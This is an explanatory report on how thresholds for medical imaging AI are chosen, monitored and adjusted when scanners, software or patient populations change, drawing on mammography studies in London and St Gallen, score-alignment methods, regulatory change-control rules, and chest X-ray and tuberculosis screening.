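Google chose a separate threshold for each service. For each London service, it used 10,000 earlier cases and kept those women out of the later tests. The research team had agreed beforehand on rules that favoured high sensitivity within limits on specificity and arbitration. The AI's weights stayed the same across all services. In the retrospective study of five services, the AI marked 6.5% of women for call-back and the first human readers marked 5.5%.

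For the live test, the team connected the AI to 12 screening sites run by the two London services and set the initial thresholds from the historical data. Software at each service checked for new clinic lists, removed the women's identifying details and sent the mammograms to Google's cloud. The median wait after screening was 17.7 minutes for the AI's result and about two days for the first human reading. The deployment was silent, meaning the AI's results did not affect anyone's care.

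The services screened 10,878 women during the test, and the analysis included 9,266 of them. It excluded women with breast implants, women with missing or extra views, and high-risk patients on a different screening schedule. In routine use, women whose images the AI cannot process would still need two human readers.

After about two weeks at both services, the AI was marking far more women for call-back than the first human reader. The team had required the AI's screening recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate to stay below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone. The team therefore used the new mammograms to raise the thresholds.

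| | Women | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 1,358 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, after the reset | 1,862 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 2,320 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, after the reset | 3,726 | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

Service 1 only just met the first limit. Two per cent of 1,862 women is about 37, and the rounded rates are consistent with a gap of 36, 37 or 38 women. Service 2 missed the limit by 3.3 percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

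A limit defined relative to human readers changes whenever their behaviour does, which also affected the result at Service 1. The AI marked 6.7% of women there, while the limit based on the first reader's rate in the first period would have allowed only 5.8%. The AI met the limit only because the first reader's rate had since risen from 3.8% to 4.7%.

The arbitration limit was probably much looser at service 2. After the reset, at most 14.7% of cases there could have gone to arbitration, even if the AI and the first reader had never marked the same woman. In the historical data, human readers alone sent 12.1% of cases to arbitration, which would put the limit at about 30%. Even if that rate had halved by 2023, the limit would still have been about 15%. A service that already arbitrates many cases can therefore meet this kind of limit while its AI marks twice as many women as its first reader.

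### Why the AUC did not change

The AI's AUC, calculated separately for each breast, was 0.98 in both the historical and the live data, with a three-month reference standard for both. The AI still ranked breasts with cancer above those without it about as well after the data shifted, so moving the threshold was a reasonable response.

However, the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the team could not have used it to foresee the extra workload. When the AI's screening recall rate rises from 6.5% to 11.3%, it recommends recall for 480 more women in every 10,000.

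It could also have missed a decline in accuracy, because the three-month standard leaves out most cancers that human readers overlooked. With only 73 cancers, the live AUC is uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction. At an AUC of 0.96, the AI would rank a healthy breast above a cancerous one twice as often as at 0.98.

### What had changed in London

Kelly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shift, of which a newer scanner model explains the most. In the retrospective data, the AI marked 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia from the same manufacturer. If the London sites had moved entirely from the old model to the new one, the expected rate would be close to the 11.3% and 12.3% that the team saw. However, women imaged on the two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the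 scanner caused the shift.

The team also points to the eight years between the data used to set the thresholds and the live test. In that time, scanners, image-processing software, patients and staff could have changed in ways that altered the AI's scores.

Human reading had changed too. Readers were calling back a smaller share of healthy women than in 2016, especially at service 2. This cannot have raised the AI's own rate, since the AI uses only the images, but it widened the gap between the AI and the first reader, which made the first limit harder to meet.

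The fourth suggestion is case mix, because cancer was more common after the reset than before it. The effect on the AI's screening recall rate must have been small, since screening found cancer in only 0.79% of the women. Even if cancer had become twice as common and the AI had marked every case, its recall rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

The share of women attending for the first time cannot explain much of the AI's rise either. In the retrospective data, the AI marked 7.1% of first-time attenders, compared with 6.5% of women overall. First human readers marked 11.8% of first-time attenders, who had no earlier mammograms for comparison, but only about 4.5% of the others. If the share of first-time attenders rose by ten percentage points, the human rate would rise by about 0.7 points while the AI's would barely move. The AI would then appear to be closer to its limit,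 or safely within it, even though it had not changed.

The scanner is the most likely main cause by elimination, though the study did not test the causes separately. Kelly and colleagues expect that moving the threshold can compensate for moderate shifts, but that large changes in how scanners produce images may require retraining the AI.

### Monitoring without outcomes

The team used the screening recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy because it was the main figure available after two weeks. It can be calculated without diagnoses, and every woman screened contributes to it. With 1,358 women, service 1's initial recall rate of 11.3% had a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.7 percentage points, so the excess was clear.

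If the AI marks about 12% of women and fewer than 1% have a cancer that screening finds, more than nine in ten of its marks are false alarms. The screening recall rate can therefore show that a threshold is too low.

But a normal rate does not show that the AI is accurate. An AI that marked 6.7% of women at random would have met the first limit at service 1 while missing nearly all the cancers. A service also cannot react to every change in the rate. Service 1 screened about 465 women a week after the reset, so even if the true rate stayed at 6.7%, the weekly rate would vary from about 4% to 9% by chance alone.

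More detailed monitoring can catch changes that a single rate misses. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, propose tracking whether the images and the AI's outputs stay stable over time, and how far its predictions have moved from those at the start of deployment. They also use the AI's uncertainty to decide which cases people should review first.

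One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between an old distribution of predictions, P, and a new one, Q:

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and each sum runs over the possible predictions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In their example, a scanner received a software update in week 6, and the divergence crossed the alert limit in week 7. The hospital paused the AI for that scanner, corrected the way it prepared the images, and restarted it after new tests. By week 10 the divergence was back to normal.

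The alert limit has to reflect ordinary variation at each site, because an important change can produce a small divergence. If the AI can only predict "call back" or "do not call back", a rise in the recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9% gives a divergence of just 0.005. A service also cannot tell from a divergence or a recall rate whether the AI now misses more cancers.

### Why 73 cancers are too few

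The higher thresholds may have cost the AI some cancers, and the live test could not show how many.

If the AI marked 67 of the 73 cancers, close to its retrospective sensitivity of 91.3% for cancers found at screening, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 83% to 96%. Comparing sensitivity before and after the reset would be even less precise, because the 73 cancers are split between the two periods and the women in those periods differed.

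The team could compare the two thresholds more precisely by applying both to the same stored scores, and it did replay the initial thresholds on the later mammograms to see what would have happened without the reset. But even if none of the 73 cancers fell between the old threshold and the new one, the higher threshold could still lose up to 4% of such cancers, because at that rate a sample of 73 would have a 5% chance of including none of those it would lose.

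Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. They expect 10,000 to 15,000 examinations to yield that many, but at London's detection rate of 0.79% it would take 19,000 to 25,000. Service 1 would need roughly a year of screening with one threshold to reach that number.

The data include no cancers diagnosed later, either between screening rounds or at the next round. If historical rates still hold, about 90 of the 9,266 women will have one. The AI marked only a quarter of such cancers in the retrospective study. They are harder to see, so more of them probably score near the threshold, where resetting it would change the AI's result.

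### Less reading, more arbitration

The live AI did not affect care, so the estimates of its effect on workload come from past mammograms. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of the two human readers with the AI at all five services. They counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings because an earlier study found that an arbitration reading took 132 seconds and a single reading took 25.

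| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening readings | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total, in single readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The AI saves one reading for each woman whose images it can process. In the simulation, about four added arbitrations per 100 such women used up 20 of the 100 readings saved. With its initial London thresholds, the AI marked about 12 women in every 100, or 5.5 more than in the retrospective study. If all of these extra women went to arbitration, they would use up another 27 readings and leave a saving of 53. Resetting the thresholds therefore affected whether the AI would save much work.

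The extra work may not fall to the people whose time the AI saves. Some services let radiographers do screening readings but not arbitration, so a service could have spare screening readers while cases queue for arbitration.

In the reader study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrations were carried out by people rather than simulated. In Google's own account of the project, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) report that the time saved in that study was 36% to 44%. Applying the five-to-one ratio to the study's published counts gives a smaller saving of about a third at each service.

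The simulation also predicted more detected cancers, but it counted cancers as detected once they reached arbitration or an assessment clinic, and people can still dismiss a correct flag. The human reader and the AI together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two readers had found. The simulated detection rate rose by 17.7% with arbitration of all call-backs and by 20.2% with arbitration of disagreements only. After real arbitration in the reader study, the rates were almost the same, at 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it. On this evidence, the AI's benefit is the time it saves, which a badly placed threshold can reduce.

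### Who may change the threshold after approval

The London team could move the threshold freely because the AI did not affect care. Warren and colleagues describe the centre's staff agreeing on the threshold in routine screening. The manufacturer would still have to find out whether the regulator treats a new threshold as a significant change to the device.

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated submissions by including a predetermined change control plan when it first seeks approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends including a list of specific planned changes, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and an assessment of their risks and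 benefits. The August 2025 edition of this nonbinding guidance has the same three parts.

A plan can allow automatic updates and local ones, such as an update for a single hospital. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is close to the London case. A manufacturer wants to retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a preset margin of the original. The manufacturer can release the new version without a new submission if it passes the planned tests, but will probably need one if the version departs from the plan.

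The London example shows that such a plan could be hard to follow for a screening threshold. Two weeks of data were enough to test a limit on the screening recall rate, but testing a limit on lost sensitivity would have required about a year of cancer cases. The manufacturer could test sensitivity sooner on stored mammograms with known outcomes, but many of these would come from the old scanners.

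In the EU and UK, manufacturers have had to report significant changes to the independent body that certifies their device, an approach that Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) calls inflexible for software that may change constantly. It is also unclear whether a new threshold counts as a significant change. NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* gives bug fixes as an example of a minor change and software that takes over a decision from its user as an example of a significant one, but a new threshold resembles neither.

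The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, supports change control plans and has published joint principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada. But UK law did not yet formally provide for such plans when the agency held a workshop on them in February 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends new guidance on what a plan may cover and when a change is significant. A national commission was due to advise on wider reform in 2026.

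MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records participants' views, not official policy. Participants thought a plan should exclude any change whose effects the manufacturer cannot adequately monitor, which could rule out resetting a threshold if the recall rate is the only evidence available quickly. They also warned that small changes can add up to a significant one. A service that raised its threshold slightly after every scanner upgrade could eventually be using an operating point far from the one the regulator had assessed, even if no single step looked large enough to report.

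## One threshold across different mammography machines

In London, the scanner was only the most likely cause of the AI's extra call-backs. The breast screening programme in the Swiss canton of St Gallen allows a more direct comparison because it used three kinds of mammography machine during the same two years. For *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 of the programme's mammograms from 2022 and 2023. The system scores each examination from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean stronger suspicion of cancer.

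The team first chose 23 as the single cut-off for all the machines because that score had the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). They then chose a cut-off for each type of machine in the same way. Of the 130 cancers in the table, screening found 115 and doctors diagnosed the other 15 within the following year.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
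| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 | 130 |
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Median score of cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 | 67 |
| Flagged at the common cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Separate cut-off | 37 | 16 | 30 | – |
| Flagged at the separate cut-off | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity at the separate cut-off | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
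| Specificity at the separate cut-off | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% | 87.7% |

The common cut-off was a poor compromise. Half of the cancers found at screening on Philips machines scored 28 or less, so a cut-off in the thirties would have missed many of them. But a cut-off low enough for Philips flagged almost a quarter of the mammograms from the other two machines.

With separate cut-offs, the AI flagged about 200 more Philips mammograms and caught four more cancers. On the Siemens machines, it flagged about 1,250 fewer mammograms and caught two fewer cancers. On the GE machines, it flagged about 280 fewer mammograms without catching fewer cancers.

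Each screening site used one type of machine at a time, so the women or the staff might also have differed between machines. After Blum and colleagues adjusted the scores for age, breast density, family history, earlier surgery and whether it was the woman's first screening, the average Philips score was still about 10 points below the others. The manufacturer had licensed the AI for all three machines, but according to one of its executives, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The team suspects that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, but did not test this.

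### How far to trust the three cut-offs

Blum and colleagues chose the cut-offs and measured their performance on the same mammograms. Picking the best cut-off for each machine this way cannot lower that machine's Youden index, so some of the improvement would have appeared even if the machines had been identical. The team had too few cancers to set some aside for a separate test. They repeated the analysis on 10,000 random resamples and got similar results, but every resample drew on the same women.

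The difference in scores between machines is too large to be an accident of this kind, but the exact cut-offs are much less certain. The best cut-off always equals the score of a woman with cancer, because raising a cut-off to the next such score removes false alarms without missing a case. On the GE machines, one cancer changes sensitivity by 4.8 percentage points, so a few more women with cancer could have moved the cut-off far from 30.

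The Youden index also gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, but a point of sensitivity is about 1.3 women with cancer and a point of specificity is about 225 women without it. Choosing the highest index therefore means accepting up to 173 false alarms to catch one more cancer. When the team applied the index to each machine separately, this limit became 158 for Siemens and 244 for GE, because cancer was rarer among the women examined on GE machines. This may be one reason the GE cut-off produced the highest rate of false alarms.

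The index also leaves out how much work the staff can do. In St Gallen, a mammogram goes to a consensus conference if either of two radiologists sees something abnormal, which happened for 6.3% of mammograms. If every AI flag went to a conference as well, even the separate cut-offs would send twice that share.

Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some machines, since sensitivity on the Philips machines was still the lowest after the change. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for separate cut-offs. The Philips sensitivity is based on 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval (59.9% to 89.6%) includes the Siemens figure. The Philips cut-off also gave the highest specificity of the three, so a lower one might have caught more cancers with an acceptable number of false positives. Radiologists found 33 of the 35 cancers and the AI flagged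 27, but this comparison favours the radiologists because their findings largely determined which cancers counted.

Other studies suggest that an AI can often rank cases about equally well on different machines. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (2023), one cut-off gave a sensitivity of 90.1% on Siemens machines and 81.8% on another manufacturer's, although the AUCs were almost equal at 0.93 and 0.92. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on 112,621 mammograms from two British sites, one with Philips machines and the other with GE machines. Only one system's AUC differed significantly between the two. These systems were predicting future cancers from mammograms that readers had judged normal, which is harder than finding a visible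 tumour.

### Matching scores without diagnoses

If the ranking holds, a clinic can correct the threshold without knowing who has cancer. The percentile matching that restored a breast cancer model's performance on a new scanner is a method called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, which Roschewitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Collect the AI's scores on images from the old scanner, such as those used to set the threshold, and on recent images from the new one. For each scanner, work out what share of scores lies below each value.
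2. Pair the values that have the same share of scores below them, and draw straight lines between neighbouring pairs.
3. Use these lines to convert every later score from the new scanner into an old-scanner score, then apply the old threshold.

The table shows invented scores for two scanners. The threshold is 0.30.

| Share of scores below | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
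| 80% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

On the old scanner, the AI flags the top 10% of images. Without a correction, it would flag half of the images from the new scanner. Suppose an image from the new scanner scores 0.50. This is a third of the way from 0.45 to 0.60, so the converted score is a third of the way from 0.20 to 0.30, or about 0.23. The AI does not flag the image. A score of 0.70 on the new scanner becomes 0.40, which is above the threshold.

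After the conversion, the AI flags the new images that originally scored 0.60 or more, which are again the top 10%. For a clinic with a single threshold, the procedure is equivalent to moving the threshold until the AI flags the same share of images as before.

In St Gallen, the method would have produced different cut-offs from the ones the team chose. If the programme had matched the other machines to Siemens and used the Siemens cut-off of 37, the AI would have flagged about 12.9% of mammograms on every machine. The Philips cut-off would have been below 16, adding about 260 flags and catching at least the same 27 cancers. The GE cut-off would have been above 30, removing about 220 flags and perhaps catching fewer cancers.

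Converting the scores has an advantage over moving the threshold when people see the scores. A radiologist in St Gallen who had learned from Siemens images that most cancers score above 50 might dismiss a Philips image with a score of 28, which was the median for cancers on that machine. Conversion would put both machines' scores on the same scale. In the experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, conversion reduced the calibration error on a new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, compared with 0.13 on the old scanner.

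### Four tests of the method

Roschewitz and colleagues tested alignment in four scenarios, starting each time from the threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity on Hologic scanners (scanner A).

The first was a move to a new site. The team used 1,000 cases to align the scores and 2,500 others to test the result, and repeated this with 500 random selections of cases. Scanner B was made by IMS Giotto, C by Siemens and D by GE.

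| | Youden index before | Youden index after |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner B | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Scanner C | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Scanner D | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Sensitivity and specificity had drifted apart on scanners C and D, and alignment brought them close together again, but the Youden index does not show this change. For example, a sensitivity of 70% with a specificity of 90% gives an index of 0.60, and so does 80% for both. The first pair produces half as many false alarms but misses one and a half times as many cancers, so a clinic would notice the difference. The results were similar for slides of lymph node tissue from two hospitals with different staining protocols, where the index stayed between 0.86 and 0.87.

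In the second scenario, a clinic gradually replaced scanner A with scanner B. In the third, it kept scanner A and added scanner B, and the number of weekly cases rose from 250 to 500. Each week, the team realigned each scanner separately, using its images from the previous two weeks. Sensitivity and specificity stayed close together throughout, but drifted far apart without alignment.

The fourth scenario simulated a software update by suddenly sharpening the images from scanner A. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed immediately, then recovered quickly as images taken after the update entered the two-week window.

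250 cases from the new scanner were enough to restore the balance, and 500 gave nearly the best possible result. A screening service can collect that many within days or weeks. But a service with a tight limit on its workload may need more. If it sets a threshold to flag 10% of 250 women, the true share of women flagged could easily be from about 6% to 14%. The London team allowed the AI's recall rate to exceed the first reader's by only 2 percentage points.

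The largest improvement is also the hardest to interpret, because all the images from scanner B came from Hungary and all the others came from the UK. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer asked how the team could know that the scanner had caused the shift. The team replied that the populations might also differ, but that alignment had restored the balance anyway. This supports the correction in that case, but it does not show how the method would perform after a larger change in population.

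### When alignment makes the threshold worse

Keeping the share of flagged images constant is only right if that share ought to stay the same. If π is the share of patients with the disease, the share that the AI flags is

π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have the disease, and the AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 34% of patients. The clinic then opens to healthier patients, and the share with the disease falls to 10%, but alignment keeps the flagged share at 34%. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI now flags 340, although only 100 are ill. Even if it ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, it must flag 240 of the 900 healthy patients, so specificity cannot exceed 73%. If the share with the disease instead rises to 50%, the AI can flag at most 340 of the 500 ill patients, so sensitivity cannot exceed 68%.

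In breast screening, where cancer is rare, the same mistake does little harm. If the number of women with cancer doubled from 6 to 12 per 1,000, an AI with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 11.0% of women instead of 10.5%, so alignment would wrongly suppress about 5 flags per 1,000 women.

In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) tested the method in November 2026 on a task where positives are common. Their AI classifies single cells in breast cancer tissue as dividing or not, which helps pathologists judge how fast a tumour is growing. The collection has 4,435 cells from 150 patients' slides, and 39% are dividing. The team trained small, fast networks to imitate a large one, set their thresholds on images from two slide scanners and tested them on images from a third.

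They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is twice the number of correctly flagged cells divided by the sum of all flagged cells and all dividing cells. To simulate a change in prevalence, they removed randomly chosen cells from the new scanner's images until 20% or 60% of the remaining cells were dividing. F1 depends on prevalence, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

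| Threshold for the new scanner | Original prevalence | 20% dividing | 60% dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| Aligned to the old scores | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.771 |
| Adjusted to the large network | 0.762 | 0.646 | 0.832 |
| Chosen with correct labels | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

At the original prevalence, alignment did almost as well as choosing the threshold with labels. When dividing cells became rarer, it did worse than leaving the threshold alone, because alignment keeps the share of flagged cells fixed. If the AI flags 39% of cells when only 20% are dividing, F1 cannot exceed 0.68 even with perfect ranking. The pattern was the same in a second small network, where alignment raised F1 from 0.765 to 0.781 at the original prevalence but lowered it from 0.661 to 0.597 when 20% of cells were dividing.

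Some methods make the opposite assumption, that only the prevalence has changed and the images look the same, and they did even worse. On one scanner, 35% of cells were dividing, but a small network flagged only 21% because the scanner's images lowered its scores. Three such methods treated the lower scores as a fall in prevalence and estimated that only 4% to 9% of cells were dividing. Averaged over the three scanners, their F1 scores at the original prevalence were between 0.52 and 0.55, compared with 0.725 for the network with no correction.

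A clinic therefore needs outside information to tell a change in the scanner from a change in the patients. Gao and colleagues got it from the large network, which was more reliable on new scanners. They ran it on a few unlabelled images and added one constant to all of the small network's scores so that the two networks agreed as closely as possible. Five images were enough to come within 0.005 of the F1 score obtained with labels. But the large network's mistakes then carry over to the small one, and with one of the four large networks they tried, the adjustment hardly helped. The experiment also covers only one collection, and removing cells changes only how common dividing cells are, while a real change of patients might also change how they look.

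Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so people can check whether the patients have changed. A clinic that knows its new prevalence can also resample the old images to match it, a correction that matters more for chest X-rays.

Alignment also cannot help if the new scanner has made the AI worse at ranking images by cancer risk, and it can hide the problem. If 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer and an AI that flags 100 women starts to catch 6 of those cancers instead of 9, alignment keeps the number of flags at 100, so the workload still looks normal.

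### How often the machines change

Before setting a threshold for each machine, a programme has to decide what counts as a different machine. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems, using test images that medical physicists took between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven software versions and three to ten versions or settings of image processing, which controls features such as contrast and sharpness.

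Some of these differences are local choices. Five screening centres used Fujifilm machines, and each had its own processing settings. Centres had also set the standard radiation dose on Siemens machines anywhere from 80% to 150% of the default, and a higher dose gives a less noisy image.

Machines also change while they are in use. Mackenzie and colleagues traced 26 Hologic machines over 14 years and found between two and six software versions running at the same time. One version stayed in use for ten years, others for only one or two. Manufacturers' update notes are sometimes incomplete, and a centre cannot always reverse an update that harms an AI's performance.

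The audit recorded settings, not AI scores, so it does not show how many of these differences would require a new threshold. But even a small difference can matter. Mackenzie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI called back several times as many women after an update that human readers could hardly see.

The audit found 36 combinations of model and software version alone. A programme could align their scores using data from 250 women for each combination, or 9,000 in total. Measuring the AI's sensitivity takes far more data. If the true sensitivity is between 85% and 90%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 140 to 200 cancers for each combination, or roughly 5,000 to 7,000 for all 36. Programmes will therefore probably be able to keep the workload steady on every kind of machine long before they know whether the AI finds cancer equally well on all of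 them.

Collections of old mammograms may not fill the gap. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) describes a collection of 40,204 mammography studies, 45.8% of which came from a single software version of the Lorad Selenia. None of the 498 systems in the audit was a Lorad Selenia.

### When the AI changes instead

Manufacturers update the AI as well. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography AI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. The manufacturer had changed the design of the newer version and trained it on more data.

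| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations scoring 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Examinations scoring 1 to 7 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 1 to 7 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers that scored 1 to 7 | 61 | 67 |

The same update can change the workload considerably at one threshold and very little at another. A service that sent every examination scoring 10 for extra reading would have had only slightly more work after the update, and would have caught 47 more of the cancers found at screening. A service that let the AI clear scores from 1 to 7 would have missed 22 fewer of these cancers, with almost no change in workload. But if it had cleared only examinations scoring 1, the share that the AI handled alone would have dropped from 12.2%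 to 9.0%.

The update raised 23 interval cancers to a score of 10 and lowered 24 others from it, so the total scoring 10 barely changed. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 moved up to 10 and 11 moved down from it. Because the update changed the ranking of the examinations, no adjustment of the threshold could have made the new version behave exactly like the old one. The new ranking was better overall, with the AUC for cancers found at screening rising from 0.949 to 0.976.

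All the mammograms came from one model of Siemens machine at two centres, so the effect on other machines might differ. Larsen and colleagues could cite only one earlier comparison of successive versions of a mammography AI. A service can make such a comparison fairly easily by running both versions on stored mammograms with known outcomes before it switches. The service cannot test a scanner update this way, because its stored mammograms all predate the new settings.

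## Chest X-ray software in hospitals and tuberculosis programmes

To choose a threshold, a hospital needs to know how many diseased patients the AI would catch and how many patients it would flag in all. Routine X-rays are needed to measure the total flagged, but they include too few diseased patients to measure how many the AI would catch. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, therefore used a different collection of chest X-rays for each measurement.

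### Sensitivity from one collection, workload from another

The first collection held 563 X-rays from an emergency department. The team had picked them to include plenty of four findings: pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), consolidation (filled-in lung tissue that suggests pneumonia), pneumothorax (air around the lung) and nodules. Six radiologists and trainees read every image. The second collection held all 15,786 upright chest X-rays that a university hospital in Munich took in 2018, almost none of which had expert labels. The method has three steps:

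1. Run the AI on the enriched collection and record its sensitivity at each threshold.
2. Apply the same thresholds to the routine X-rays and record the share that the AI flags, called the alert rate. This step needs no labels.
3. Plot sensitivity against alert rate and choose a point on the curve.

The enriched collection saved experts a lot of reading. It contained 58 cases of pneumothorax. Only about 2.5% of the hospital's outpatients had the condition, so experts would have had to read about 2,300 routine outpatient X-rays to find as many cases.

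Rudolph and colleagues lowered each threshold until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would have raised the alert rate by more than one percentage point. They did this separately for inpatients and outpatients. To check the results, another radiologist read 200 random X-rays from each group. The table compares the developer's thresholds with the revised ones.

| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Alert rate |
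|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, outpatients | 0.145 → 0.009 | 46.8% → 87.2% | 10.6% → 44.0% |
| Effusion, inpatients | 0.145 → 0.033 | 76.3% → 93.5% | 40.6% → 59.1% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 0.185 → 0.044 | 53.2% → 97.9% | 18.2% → 69.9% |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 0.185 → 0.090 | 58.6% → 82.8% | 33.8% → 56.8% |
| Nodules, outpatients | 0.089 → 0.022 | 81.3% → 93.8% | 26.9% → 65.4% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 0.089 → 0.186 | 90.9% → 90.9% | 38.7% → 22.0% |

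The lower thresholds look worthwhile for effusions. Among outpatients, they would add about 1,200 alerts a year and catch roughly 340 more effusions, or one for every three or four extra alerts. The developer's threshold for nodules in inpatients was too low, and raising it removed almost 2,000 alerts a year. The AI still caught the same share of nodules, but the check sample contained only 11 of them. The sample had only five outpatient cases of pneumothorax. The AI found four of them at both thresholds, while the alert rate rose from 4.6% to 20.4%.

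If radiologists read only the flagged X-rays, the deferral rate would equal the alert rate. A hospital that did this for all four findings would defer every X-ray with at least one flag. With the revised outpatient thresholds, it would defer at least 69.9% of X-rays, because that is the alert rate for consolidation alone.

### What the method assumes

The alert rates come from the hospital's own patients, but the sensitivities in the first step come from the enriched collection. The method assumes that a threshold catches the same share of diseased patients in both groups, and the check sample shows that this can be badly wrong. At the developer's threshold for effusion, sensitivity was 76.3% in inpatients and 46.8% in outpatients, a difference too large to be explained by chance, so a single figure from the enriched collection cannot be right for both. Inpatients may have larger effusions,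 which would make this a severity shift, but the study did not measure effusion size. Because sensitivity can differ this much, a hospital that uses the method should still have an expert read a few hundred of its own X-rays.

The stopping rule also takes less account of local prevalence than it appears to. Let π be the share of patients with the disease. When sensitivity rises by one percentage point and the false positive rate by x points, the alert rate rises by

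π + (1 − π)x

points. This equals one exactly when x equals one, whatever the value of π. The cut-off where sensitivity and the false positive rate rise equally fast is the one with the highest Youden index. So if diseased and healthy patients looked the same in both collections, the rule would pick the Youden cut-off at every prevalence. That inpatients and outpatients ended up with different thresholds presumably reflects differences in their images.

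The number of extra alerts a hospital accepts for each additional case depends on the prevalence, π. At the stopping point it is 1/π, which is about 2 for effusion in inpatients and 40 for pneumothorax in outpatients. Rudolph and colleagues present their thresholds as the lowest that could be justified, and a hospital can choose any threshold between those and the developer's.

### When the score decides who gets a test

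In tuberculosis screening, the score usually determines who gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The software replaces the person who would have read the X-ray. The World Health Organization (WHO) has allowed this for people aged 15 and over since 2021, in a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reprints WHO's June 2025 announcement that six products met its standards. Anyone who screens positive should still have a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

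Tuberculosis programmes, like hospitals that defer images to radiologists, can handle only a limited number of cases a day. If the threshold is too low, more people are sent for laboratory tests than the laboratory can process, which creates a backlog. People who score below the threshold usually get neither a test nor a human reading, so a missed case goes unnoticed. Programmes also set their thresholds locally, which has produced unusually good records of how the same software performs in different places.

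WHO advises each programme to calibrate its threshold and then keep comparing the software's results with human readings, laboratory results and the share of X-rays marked abnormal. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* distinguishes screening, where fewer than 5% of people typically have tuberculosis, from triage of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, where 10–20% do. People found by screening tend to have earlier disease, so screening may need a different threshold to reach the same sensitivity.

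### Twelve products in South Africa

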